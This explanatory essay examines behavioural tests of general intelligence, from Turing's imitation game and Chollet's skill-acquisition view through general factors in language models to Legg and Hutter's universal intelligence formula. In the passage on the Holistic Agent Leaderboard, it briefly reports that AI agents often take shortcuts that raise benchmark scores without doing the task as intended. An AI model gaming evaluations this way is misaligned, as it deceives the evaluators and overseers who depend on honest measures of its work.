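# Behavioural Tests of General Intelligence: Novel Tasks, Learning Efficiency and Their Limits

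## What does it mean to judge general intelligence by behaviour?

General intelligence is the ability to do well at many different tasks, including tasks that nobody foresaw. Most people agree that humans have it and that a pocket calculator, which only does arithmetic, does not. They disagree about whether some animals have it to some degree and whether machines now do. This is hard to settle because scientists do not agree on what inside a mind makes it generally intelligent. A behavioural criterion avoids this difficulty because it is a standard based only on what a system does, such as the answers it gives, the moves it makes and the problems it solves, and not on how it works inside.

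Judging intelligence by behaviour is attractive because the same standard can apply to people, crows and computer programs. It may also be the only standard available, since an outsider can perceive an agent's intelligence only through its intelligent behaviour, as *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) points out. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) adopts a behavioural working definition that excludes narrow specialists and takes no position on what a system is made of or how it works. The same paper stresses that humans are the only general intelligence available to study, so it is easy to mistake a human peculiarity for a requirement. A behavioural criterion reduces that risk but does not remove it, because somebody, normally a human, still has to choose the tasks.

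### Turing's imitation game

The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed the first well-known criterion of this kind for machines. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the question "Can machines think?", which he thought too vague to discuss, with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator. A machine then takes the man's part, and Turing asks whether the interrogator will be wrong as often as before. Typing prevents voice and appearance from influencing the interrogator, and the questions can cover almost any human pursuit. Turing's examples include a request for a sonnet, a sum and a chess problem. He predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine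 correctly after five minutes. Language models (programs that learn to produce text from enormous quantities of it) have since reached that level in trials.

Those figures were a prediction, and anyone who runs the game can make it longer and stricter. Failing it doesn't prove much either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* notes that Turing offered success as good grounds for crediting intelligence, not as a requirement for it, in reply to the complaint that the game favours creatures who can chat with us. A machine that refused on principle to pretend to be human would lose at once, however intelligent it was. An animal or an alien that did well would have the same claim to intelligence as a computer that did.

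Turing also compared the game to a viva voce, an oral examination used to find out whether a pupil understands something or has merely learnt it by rote. In his example, the examiner asks a poet whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day" in a line of a sonnet. The poet replies that it would not scan, so the examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would. Follow-up questions like this help to expose rote learning because a pupil can rehearse the sonnet and even a defence of it, but would find it much harder to rehearse every turn the conversation might take.

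The reasoning behind the game is still in use. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argued that existing AI systems are generally intelligent by reasonable standards. People judge one another to be intelligent based on conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside anyone's head, and the researchers see no fair reason to treat machines differently. They think that no single test is decisive, but that evidence accumulates. The philosopher Tim Maudlin disagreed in the comments on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a report on the piece by the philosophy site Daily Nous. He raised the old objection that a vast table of stored answers could produce the right behaviour with no intelligence at all. He added that inferring intelligence from behaviour means looking for the best explanation of that behaviour,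 and a good explanation has to fit everything one knows. For example, a glance is enough to identify real fruit in a grocer's shop, but not after one learns that many people have been making convincing imitations.

Maudlin takes this to show that the inference fails for present-day computers. His fruit example supports only the weaker conclusion that the same performance can be strong evidence about one system and weak evidence about another, depending on how each came to perform that way.

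### Skill and intelligence

Skill is how well a system performs a given task, however it came to do so. Chess programs show that a system can be very skilled at one task without being generally intelligent. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and today's best chess programs can beat any human player, but such programs cannot add up a bill or follow a recipe. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), which underlies much of the later work on testing, the AI researcher François Chollet recalls that many people in the 1970s thought chess required the whole of rational thought. The people who built the champion program learned how to make a machine play chess, but very little about minds.

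It is a mistake to judge a program's general intelligence by its chess as we would a person's. A person who plays chess well must have learned to, presumably with the same general ability that would have let them learn law or carpentry, so their chess is evidence of that ability. Deep Blue's engineers supplied its search method and much of its knowledge of what makes a position good, so its play was mostly evidence of their general intelligence.

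ARC Prize, which runs the tests descended from Chollet's paper, states in *ARC-AGI Series* that developers with unlimited training data, or unlimited freedom to build in priors, can give a system as much skill at a chosen task as they like. Priors are the knowledge a system has before it meets a task, whether inborn, programmed or learned earlier. Chollet concludes that intelligence lies in how efficiently a system acquires new skills, and that a high level of skill is at most a by-product.

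*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's proposal, grants that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that intelligence is only that. Chen and colleagues object more firmly. A commenter at Daily Nous quotes a passage in which they observe that a chess master who needed ten years to reach mastery plays just as well as one who needed a single year. That is true of chess, but anyone betting on which of the two would learn bridge sooner would favour the one who mastered chess faster, and that judgement is much closer to what people mean when they call someone intelligent.

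Whether current systems count as generally intelligent depends on which of these views is used. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) examined the claim that current systems already have artificial general intelligence (AGI, the usual term for general intelligence in a machine) because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. He tested the claim against several families of definition, using evidence published in 2024 and 2025. Definitions based on task performance supported it, while those based on human ability profiles or skill acquisition did not. Economic definitions could not settle the question without data on machines replacing labour. He did the scoring alone, with no independent check, and the systems have changed since. But he applied every definition to the same evidence, so ignorance of what the systems could do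 is unlikely to explain the different results.

### How researchers train and test machines

If the worth of a performance depends on how the system came by it, some vocabulary for the preparation of machines is unavoidable.

Most current AI systems learn from examples, called training data. An automatic procedure adjusts millions or billions of numbers inside the system until its outputs fit these examples. The developers then try the system on test data, which are examples they kept back, to find out whether it has learned anything beyond the training data. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule, so that different systems can be compared. A language model learns in this way to predict the next fragment of text, using training data that includes a large part of the public internet. Further training enables it to answer questions, write programs and follow instructions.

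Benchmark questions, and often their answers, end up on the internet and then in the data used to train AI systems. Researchers call this contamination, and the term also covers close copies of test tasks. A contaminated score may reflect memory rather than reasoning. The standard defence is a private test set, which the organisers withhold from developers. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games, uses this approach. According to *Schema* (2026), it has 25 public games that anyone can study, 55 semi-private games on which only the organisers run evaluations, and 55 more that they reserve for a competition.

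Since about 2024, developers have trained language models to write out a long stretch of working before they answer, which is known as reasoning at test time. The model uses more computation on the problem, sometimes a great deal more, but its internal numbers stay as they were at the end of training. A score therefore depends partly on how much working the testers allow and pay for.

A model's score also depends on the harness, the software around the model that controls its tools, its memory and what it sees at each step. A language model alone only turns text into text, so to play a game or repair a program it needs a harness to pass it the state of the screen, carry out the moves it chooses and keep notes of what it has tried. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) compares fixed harnesses with ones whose memory, and in some cases also tools and stored skills,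 change automatically in response to feedback. The changing harnesses brought clear benefits on two game benchmarks. A fair comparison of two models therefore has to use the same harness for both. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, describe one attempt to do this, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which tests agents (AI systems that act through many steps) on nine benchmarks with a common harness. Its designers also automated the inspection of the agents' logs, because agents often find shortcuts that raise a score without doing the task as intended, and ordinary evaluations seldom catch them.

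### Breadth, novelty and improvement

Three kinds of behaviour often serve as evidence of general intelligence: success across many tasks, success on tasks the system has not met before, and improvement with experience. The chess program lacks all three, but any one of them can be misleading on its own.

Testing many tasks is the most obvious way to guard against narrow skill, but it can fail if the developer knows the tasks in advance. For a test of fifty tasks, a company could write fifty separate programs, each as limited as Deep Blue, and add a switch that sends each task to the right one. The combined system would get full marks but could not do a fifty-first task. Chollet makes this criticism of fixed batteries of tests, including those borrowed from human intelligence testing. Such batteries work tolerably for people because people do not come with a purpose-built module for every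 item, whereas a developer who has read the battery can build those modules into a system.

Success on a novel task, one that neither the system's training nor its designers prepared it for, is better evidence of general intelligence than success on familiar tasks. But it is hard to confirm that a task is novel. Nobody can easily search everything a large language model was trained on, and a search for exact copies would miss a paraphrase, a translation, or the same puzzle with the colours changed. Even a newly written puzzle may be an old one in a different form. Novelty also comes in degrees, so a tester who reports that a task was new needs to say how new and compared with what.

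This trouble can remain when a tester looks for improvement with experience. Such improvement shows that a system has gained an ability it did not have at the start, but that ability may be narrow. A chess program that plays millions of games against itself gets better only at chess. To count towards general intelligence, the improvement would have to come from modest experience or carry over to the next problem, and preferably both. A tester who sees only that scores rise also cannot always tell whether a system is working out the rules or trying stored methods until one fits.

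Each of the three approaches has a different weakness, so test designers combine them. For example, a bundle of fifty programs fails on new tasks, and a memorised answer doesn't help in an environment that has to be explored. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes one such combination, a varied set of new games without instructions. The player must discover both the rules and the goal, and the foundation scores how efficiently the player acts compared with people.

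### New to the system, or new to its developers?

Much confusion about novelty comes from not specifying who or what a task is supposed to be new to. Chollet distinguishes system-centric generalisation, a system's ability to handle situations it has not encountered, from developer-aware generalisation, its ability to handle situations that neither it nor its developers have encountered.

Ordinary test data measures only how well a program handles cases that are new to it, even if its developer anticipated them. Suppose an engineer trains a program to tell photographs of cats from photographs of dogs, then tests it on photographs it has not seen. She knew it would face cats and dogs and may have designed it accordingly, so the program's score also reflects whatever knowledge she built in. To assess developer-aware generalisation, an evaluator must treat the engineer and the program as a single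 system and test it on problems outside the experience of both. ARC Prize includes this requirement in its definition of AGI, which calls for a system that can adapt to problems it has not seen and that its creators did not anticipate.

Games with computer-generated levels show most clearly how much the two measures differ. A program can produce an endless supply of different levels, so a system that plays well on new ones has not memorised them. But developers who know the generator, or who can train on enough of its output, can prepare for all its levels at once. Chollet therefore regards success on new levels as a modest achievement.

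Chollet arranges such achievements on a scale. Programs at the bottom do not need to generalise, such as one that plays noughts and crosses by running through every possible game. A system with local generalisation, or robustness, handles new examples of a familiar task, as the cat-and-dog program does. Broad generalisation, or flexibility, covers a wide category of related tasks, including situations the developers could not have foreseen. A household robot that could make coffee in any stranger's kitchen would qualify. Extreme generalisation extends to entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with anything the system has met. Chollet's example is living things, especially humans.

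A private test set only partly ensures that tasks are new to both the system and its developers. If the organisers keep it secret, its tasks are new to the system, but they are only partly new to the developers, because the published examples show what kind of task to expect. A developer can study 25 public games, guess the principles behind the hidden ones and train a system on thousands of imitations. A language model's training data is also so large that it may include a task its developers have never heard of. In that case, their surprise at a good answer is no evidence that the task was new to the model.

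## Why would success on many different tasks point to one general ability?

A tester who cannot be sure that any one task was new to a system can still look for a pattern across many tasks. Psychologists have done this with people for more than a century. They found that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem to have little in common, and many concluded that one general ability underlies all the scores. The same pattern appears in language models, but several different causes would produce it, and some don't involve a general ability.

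### Spearman's correlations

The British psychologist Charles Spearman set out the argument in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (1904). In one experiment, he tested how small a difference the 24 oldest children of a village school in Berkshire could detect between two musical notes, two shades of grey or two weights. He looked for the difference each child could judge correctly eight times in ten. Spearman chose telling sensations apart because he wanted the simplest mental act that still seemed to him intellectual. He then compared the results with separate estimates of the children's intelligence.

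A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores go together. It is 1 if they rise and fall exactly in step, 0 if they show no tendency to rise or fall together, and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. The average correlation across a wide range of human mental tests is about 0.45 to 0.50, according to research reviewed by Ilić and Gignac (2023) in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*. Psychologists call this pattern of positive correlations the positive manifold. Spearman explained it by a general factor, g, a single quantity that accounts for much of the correlation between different tests. According to Science News' *Essence of g*, he had trouble defining what g measured, but he thought it was more than a statistic and connected it with "mental energy".

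In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, David Krakauer (2026) distinguishes psychometric g from psychological g. Psychometric g is a pattern in test scores, and the evidence for it is very good. Psychological g is a single mental capacity proposed as the cause of that pattern, and psychologists have argued about it since Spearman's time.

### How to extract a general factor

Suppose a large group of people take four tests, and every pair of tests correlates at 0.5. If we scale the scores so that each test has a variance of 1 (variance measures how widely the scores spread), the total variance is 4. We then look for the weighted sum of the four scores that captures as much of this variance as possible. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, because otherwise larger weights would inflate the result.

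Here every pair of tests has the same correlation, so the best weights are equal, at one half each. The variance of the weighted sum is the total of all the entries in the four-by-four correlation table, multiplied by one half times one half. The table has four 1s, for each test's correlation with itself, and twelve entries of 0.5. These add up to 10, so the variance is 2.5. Statisticians call this number the first eigenvalue of the table, and the weighted sum the first principal component. It captures 2.5 of the total variance of 4, or 62.5%. If the tests had been uncorrelated, the best sum would have captured only 25%.

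The percentage depends partly on how many tests there are. For k tests that all correlate at r, the first component takes a share of

(1 + (k − 1) × r) / k

With r at 0.5, the share is 75% for two tests and 51% for fifty. The share also depends on the method. Factor analysis, which Spearman used, treats each score as a mixture of g and something specific to that test. If g enters each of the four tests with a weight of about 0.71, any two of them will correlate at 0.71 × 0.71, or about 0.5, and g accounts for half of the variance. So two researchers using different methods can correctly report 62.5% and 50% from the same data.

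### The same correlations without a general ability

Spearman's critics accepted the correlations but looked for other causes. In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson argued that the correlations could arise if each test drew on its own sample from a large pool of small, unrelated abilities.

If the mind has 1,000 such abilities, all equally variable, and a test score is the sum of the 500 that the test needs, then two tests that each draw 500 at random will share about 250. Their correlation is the shared part divided by the whole, 250/500, or 0.5. Four such tests therefore give the same table as before, with the same first eigenvalue of 2.5. Yet only about 60 of the 1,000 abilities enter into all four tests, and with ten tests the number falls to about one. The weights also match, because a person's total over all 1,000 abilities correlates at 0.71 with every test, as g does.

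This total is a fair summary of a person, and a defender of g might say it deserves to be called general ability. But a person can raise it only by raising the small abilities, and each of those helps only with the tests that draw on it. Krakauer cites a similar view from Savi and colleagues, who treat g as an index that summarises a system without causing anything in it.

Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed another mechanism, mutualism, in 2006. In their model, abilities start out uncorrelated and help one another grow. For example, a child with a large vocabulary may follow arithmetic lessons more easily, and a child who is good with quantities may get more out of a science book. In a simple version, each ability's final level equals its own natural limit plus a fixed fraction of the level of every other ability. If four abilities have unrelated limits and the fraction is about 0.16,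 their final levels all correlate at 0.5, which gives the same table as before.

Thomson's model can accommodate two findings about people that seem to favour a real general ability. The first is that g scores from independently constructed test batteries correlate with one another at more than 0.95. In the model, two large batteries each draw on nearly all the small abilities, so their total scores have to correlate closely. The second is that g predicts school results, job performance and health, which the model explains by noting that a job or a school career also draws on a large sample of the small abilities.

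### General factors in animals

Ilić and Gignac list studies that found a general factor in orangutans, dogs and deer, and Krakauer adds mice. If these results hold up, a positive manifold does not require language or schooling. But the results do not show that the animals have a general intellectual ability, because experimenters cannot instruct an animal to try its hardest. A hungry or bold dog may do better on every task that offers food, in which case the factor would partly measure appetite or temperament. Krakauer, citing Burkart and colleagues' 2017 review *The evolution of general intelligence*, notes that the dispute over whether g is a cause or only a summary has spread to other species.

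### General factors in language models

Language models are convenient subjects because thousands of them have taken the same tests. Ilić and Gignac began with 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and removed near-duplicates until 591 remained. They chose 12 tests, covering arithmetic, algebra, history, ethics, health and everyday reasoning, to represent four broad abilities from a standard list of human abilities. All the correlations between tests were positive, averaging 0.73. A general factor accounted for 66% of the variance, compared with 40 to 50% in people. They also expected the four broad abilities to appear as narrower factors, but they could recover only one, a blend of knowledge and reading.

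Some of this extra strength probably comes from the tests themselves. Longer tests give steadier scores, which raises correlations, and one of the tests had more than 10,000 questions. Among the six tests with 52 questions or fewer, the average correlation was 0.63. All twelve tests were also text-based and none measured spatial ability, so they had more in common than the parts of a good human test battery.

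Later studies used other models and tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed ten widely used benchmarks. *AGC-Bench* (Beaty, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) combined 67 sets of creative tasks, including stories, jokes and scientific ideas, into six domains. Krakauer collected results for 39 well-known models, released between 2019 and 2025, on 14 benchmarks. More than half of the possible scores were missing, so his main analysis covers five benchmarks and the 19 models with results on all five.

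| Study | Models | Tests | Variance explained by the first factor or component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Beaty and colleagues | 83 | 6 domains | 81.5% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

These figures are closer than they look. Ilić and Gignac used a factor model, and the formula above implies that a first principal component would have accounted for at least 75% of the variance in their data. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* treats its own result as evidence of a general capability, but also as a sign that many benchmarks measure the same thing. Beaty and colleagues could compare models with people on five of their tasks, and found that creativity was significantly more general in the models.

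The factor may also be weakening. Krakauer grouped his models by release date. The first component explained 92% of the variance on the five benchmarks among seven models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 77% among seven from April to September 2024. It explained 64% on four benchmarks in the last period, when models that reason at length before answering began to appear, but Krakauer has only four models from that period. He attributes the decline to developers specialising in different things, such as programming or long chains of reasoning.

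That may be right, but seven models is a very small sample, and no significance test is possible with four, as Krakauer acknowledges. Ceiling effects could also explain the result. The best models were approaching full marks on some of these benchmarks, and correlations tend to shrink when scores cluster near the maximum, regardless of how the models work internally.

Krakauer's other evidence for specialisation is weaker than it appears. After subtracting the general component, he finds that seven of the ten remaining correlations are negative, with an average of −0.24, and he infers that models gain one ability at the expense of another. But the subtraction itself makes correlations negative. In the example of the four tests, removing the first component leaves every pair correlated at −0.33, even though the example involves no trade-off between abilities. For five tests with nearly equal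 weights, the average has to be about −0.25, close to the figure he reports. The grouping of the remaining correlations is more interesting, with competition mathematics going with graduate-level science and school arithmetic with programming.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, puts the idea of one general capability to practical use. Most benchmarks become too easy within a few years, so none of them can compare an early model with a recent one. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe how to join many benchmarks into one scale. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark follows the formula

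score = σ(α × (C − D))

where C is the capability of the model, D is the difficulty of the benchmark, and α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The symbol σ stands for an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. If α is 2, a model one unit above the difficulty should score 88%, and a model one unit below it 12%. A computer then searches for the values of C, D and α that best fit all the known scores. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared, provided that other models link their tests.

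Ho and colleagues fitted this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The index has since grown to cover 264 models and 59 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. Epoch AI compares it to an IQ test and sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (2025) scores 150. In theory, a ten-point gain represents the same improvement anywhere on the scale. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that this spacing comes from the statistical model's assumptions, as it does with IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 need not equal the step from 115 to 130.

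The index cannot show that capability has a single dimension, because its formula assumes this. Ho and colleagues say that the assumption is false and that they made it for simplicity. One number per model still accounted for, on average, 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81% on those with more than 40. The ranking also does not depend much on Epoch's choice of benchmarks. *Messier* (2026) fits a similar formula to a different collection of results, and its ranking of 74 models correlates with Epoch's at 0.84.

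On this scale, Ho and colleagues found that the capability of the best models rose by about 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and by 0.69 a year afterwards. The models did better across the benchmarks as a whole, but the rise would have looked the same if developers had improved them on each kind of task separately.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for further dimensions in the same kind of data. The first component explained only about half of the variance, much less than in Krakauer's five benchmarks, but Epoch AI used more tests, and more varied ones. A second component was borderline statistically significant. It separated models that were good at long practical tasks on a computer, but poor at vision and advanced mathematics, from models with the opposite profile. The five models at the practical end were all versions of Anthropic's Claude from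 2024 and 2025, hence the name "Claudiness".

The *ADELE technical blog* notes that studies of language models have reported one, two or three factors. It attributes the differences to changes in the models studied and to sets of benchmarks that cover too few kinds of task.

### Differences between systems, not parts of a system

The number of factors can change with the choice of models because a factor describes how the models in a group differ from one another, not a component of any one model. If the group were a thousand exact copies of one language model, they would all get the same scores, so there would be no correlations between tasks and no general factor, even though each copy could do everything the original could.

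A strong general factor can also appear among systems that are all bad at everything, as long as some are consistently worse than others. Gignac and Szodorai had earlier proposed defining artificial general intelligence simply as a positive manifold, which can occur at any level of ability. That definition is workable for a psychologist who studies populations, but it doesn't help determine whether a particular system is generally intelligent.

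A general factor could appear even among systems that are each just a bundle of fifty single-task programs. Suppose a hundred companies sell such bundles, and those with bigger budgets can buy better programs for every task. If budget accounts for half of the variance in scores on each task, and the rest is luck that is independent from task to task, then any two tasks will correlate at 0.5. These correlations would come from differences in budget, not from a general ability in any of the bundles.

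Several shared factors could have the same effect in real language models, most obviously release date. Later models are better at almost everything, and Epoch AI warns that this makes benchmarks correlate more strongly when they cover models from many different years. To correct for this, Krakauer fitted a straight line to the scores on each benchmark over time and analysed how far each model lay above or below it. The share of the first component fell from 90% to 77%, so time explains part of the general factor in his data, but not most of it.

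Model size could also explain the general factor. In Ilić and Gignac's sample, the number of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) correlated at 0.54 with it, and the gains were steepest up to about 10 billion parameters. Krakauer adds that models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, and that developers know the benchmarks and work to improve their models' scores on them, which has no real equivalent in human testing.

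Some of these causes don't count against general ability. If a larger network learns everything more easily, then size produces general ability. But there may be no general ability if a larger network only has more room for separate facts and routines. The correlation between size and scores could be the same in both cases.

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds in which benchmark scores would look much the same. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, and developers do all of it because customers want models that can do many things. Epoch AI sees slight evidence for the contingent world in the Claude models, because Anthropic's focus on programming had not made them exceptional at advanced mathematics.

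A training experiment would be more informative than further correlations. If researchers trained a system on one kind of task and its scores rose on tasks that shared no content or method with that kind, the result would be hard to explain with Thomson's model. Epoch AI suggests the simpler check of finding an uncontaminated benchmark of some unusual skill and seeing whether scores on it follow the general dimension. As with any supposedly novel task, it is hard to know what the models' training data contained.

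## Can intelligence be defined as average success over all possible environments?

A general factor describes a group of systems that have all taken the same tests, so it cannot give the intelligence of one system on its own. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a definition that applies to a single system. They condensed some 70 definitions into the statement that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They included every environment that a computer program could produce and defined an agent's intelligence as its average success over all of them, with simpler environments counting for more.

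### The formula

An agent here is anything that chooses actions, and an environment is anything that responds with an observation and a numerical reward. The reward replaces instructions, which a dog or a simple program may not understand. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation and the money is the reward. Always guessing one head is the best strategy with fair coins, but an intelligent player who noticed that the coins were biased would change strategy. Playing chess or writing a novel would fit the same scheme.

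The universal intelligence of an agent is

Υ(π) = the sum, over all μ in E, of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π is the agent.
- μ is one environment, and E is the set of all computable environments whose total reward can never exceed 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, averaged over any chance events.
- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces the environment. It is called the Kolmogorov complexity.
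- Υ (the Greek capital upsilon) is the result, which lies between 0 and 1.

K depends on the computer that runs the programs, so Legg and Hutter fix one and call it the reference machine. Each extra bit of program length halves an environment's weight.

The weights have to be unequal because there are infinitely many environments and, as *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) points out, nobody can average evenly over an infinite set like this one. Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests already rely on it. Nearly everyone continues 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the first four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth. Weighting environments by simplicity rewards agents, on average, for choosing the simpler explanation,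 which here gives 10.

Deep Blue would score very low on this measure. The rules of chess take a fairly long program, so chess has a small weight, and Deep Blue can do nothing in other environments. A crude learner that keeps a table of which action has worked best after each observation would beat it, because almost every environment has some regularity that the table can capture. The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter had described earlier and that no real computer could run. AIXI weights every computable environment consistent with its experience by simplicity, then takes the action with the highest expected reward.

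### A specialist and a generalist

Suppose there are only three environments, whose shortest programs are 3, 5 and 10 bits long. A specialist gets the maximum reward in the simplest environment and nothing in the others, while a generalist gets half the maximum in all three.

| Shortest program | Weight | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 bits | 0.125 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 5 bits | 0.03125 | 0 | 0.5 |
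| 10 bits | 0.00098 | 0 | 0.5 |
| **Universal intelligence** | | **0.125** | **0.079** |

The specialist gets the higher total, although a measure of general intelligence should rank the generalist higher. The example is a little unfair because the full formula includes infinitely many other environments where the generalist could score more. But to match the specialist's total, the generalist would need to score 0.5 in about 95 more ten-bit environments in which the specialist scored nothing.

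Now suppose we switch to a reference machine on which the first environment takes 10 bits and the last takes 3. The specialist's score falls from 0.125 to about 0.001 while the generalist's stays at 0.079, so the generalist now ranks higher even though neither agent has changed.

### Success in trivial environments

The first result shows that success in trivial environments can raise an agent's score. A very short program cannot produce much of a challenge. It might give a reward whenever the agent presses the same button.

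Legg and Hutter can reply that the specialist can never get more than 0.125 from its one environment, and that an agent with a very high score must do well in most simple environments and reasonably well in many complex ones. This is a good defence of high scores but a weaker one of middling scores, where an agent that does a few trivial things perfectly can outscore one that does many things fairly well.

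Complexity is also different from difficulty. Legg and Hutter describe an environment with a rich structure that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. It is very complex, but an agent that does nothing succeeds in it. They still weight environments by complexity, because Occam's razor concerns the simplicity of explanations of the world, not of good solutions.

### The choice of reference machine

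Any general-purpose computer can run programs written for any other if it has a translator, so changing the reference machine changes K by at most the translator's length. A translator of a few hundred bits hardly matters for an object whose shortest program is a million bits long. But most of the weight in the formula belongs to environments with very short programs, and each bit added to or removed from a program's length halves or doubles the weight. In the example above, a change of seven bits divided the specialist's score by 128.

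Leike and Hutter (2015) later showed how serious this problem is in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, by deliberately constructing bad reference machines. One gives a weight of 0.999 to an environment in which the agent's first action determines whether it receives the maximum reward or no reward forever. Every agent then scores above 0.999 or below 0.001, depending on its first action.

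Another construction, which Leike and Hutter call the dogmatic prior, starts from any fixed policy that a computer could follow, such as doing nothing. It gives most of the weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but gives no reward after the first departure from it. With the right choice of reference machine, doing nothing can score arbitrarily close to the maximum. A version of AIXI built for a bad reference machine can also score close to the minimum on an ordinary one. Leike and Hutter conclude that this kind of intelligence is "entirely subjective" unless someone finds a natural reference machine.

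The usual defence is that nobody would choose such machines. Legg and Hutter expected that switching between simple machines would make little difference to highly intelligent agents, and that natural choices of machine would rank simple agents in much the same order. A very powerful agent could also learn which environments a strange machine gives more weight, if the tester let it practise on sample environments first.

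A natural machine is hard to define precisely, however. Markus Müller tried to rank machines by how easily they imitate one another, but proved that the ranking he was looking for does not exist. Another idea is to accept only machines that need just a short translator to and from a standard machine, but somebody has to choose the standard, and the rule would still admit bad machines. For example, one dogmatic machine makes an agent keep to its policy whenever the policy's expected reward is more than a thousandth of the maximum. Leike and Hutter's figures imply that this machine needs only ten extra bits to run an ordinary machine's programs.

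These constructions show that the formula alone does not determine who is more intelligent. Testers would have to try several sensible reference machines to find out whether their rankings differ.

### No free lunch

If the set of environments is finite, each can be given the same weight. But if the set contains every possible problem of a given size, all learners do equally well on average, so the average cannot distinguish more intelligent learners from less intelligent ones.

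A learner sees the first three digits of a four-digit binary sequence and guesses the fourth, with all 16 possible sequences equally likely. If it sees 0, 1, 0, the full sequence is either 0100 or 0101. Guessing 1, which continues the pattern, is right in one of these two cases, and so is guessing 0. The same is true after every other beginning, so every possible learner is right exactly half the time.

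In the 1990s, David Wolpert and William Macready proved general results of this kind, known as the no-free-lunch theorems. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) explains that, across all problems, any method of searching for the best solution loses to random search as much as it wins, when wins and losses are weighted by size. In *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Igel and Toussaint give the exact condition for a finite set of problems. All methods are equal on average if and only if every problem is equally likely and shuffling the values of any problem in the set produces another problem in the set. They add that the kinds of problem people meet in practice are unlikely to satisfy this condition.

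Some critics took the no free lunch theorems to mean that universal intelligence is impossible. Legg and Hutter answer that the theorems do not apply to their measure, because it gives simpler environments more weight. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) even calls it absurd to suppose that random data are as likely as structured data in the real world. The same preference for simplicity can also help a learner in many fields. In *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) describe a classification method that performs well on all problems structured enough for a program to compress. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) likewise argues that a preference for simplicity is enough for learning from simple data.

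This reply works against the claim that no agent can be generally better than another. It is less successful as a justification of these particular weights:

- *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (2016) proves that some search methods do beat others under a simplicity weighting, provided that there are enough possible solutions to search, but the advantage need not be large.
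- *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* points out that unequal weights are not enough by themselves. If we average over all possible ways of weighting the problems, the methods come out equal again.

One agent is therefore better than another only under a weighting of environments that favours it. Anyone who says it is better in our world must also claim that our world is simple in roughly the sense defined by the reference machine. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the weights.

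### From a definition to a test

Nobody can calculate an agent's universal intelligence exactly, because no general method exists for calculating K. Proving that a program is the shortest requires ruling out every shorter program, and some of those never finish. No procedure can always tell a program that will never finish from one that just needs more time.

Legg and Hutter accept this because they were offering a definition, not a test. They compare defining intelligence to defining randomness. If we defined randomness as passing a fixed list of tests, someone could construct a perfectly regular sequence that passed them all. They think it is better to keep the strict definition and look for tests that approximate it.

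One such test, José Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado's C-test, had already existed since 1998. Candidates must supply the next letter in sequences of measured complexity. An easy item is a, d, g, j, where the answer is m. A harder one is a, a, z, c, y, e, x, which interleaves two sequences and continues with g. The C-test replaces K with a measure that can be calculated because it counts a program's running time as well as its length. Each item also has one answer that is much simpler than the others, so the choice of reference machine matters less. Legg and Hutter's main criticism is that candidates only watch a sequence and never have to explore. The format is still used in *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026), which presents a C-test that takes language models as its reference.

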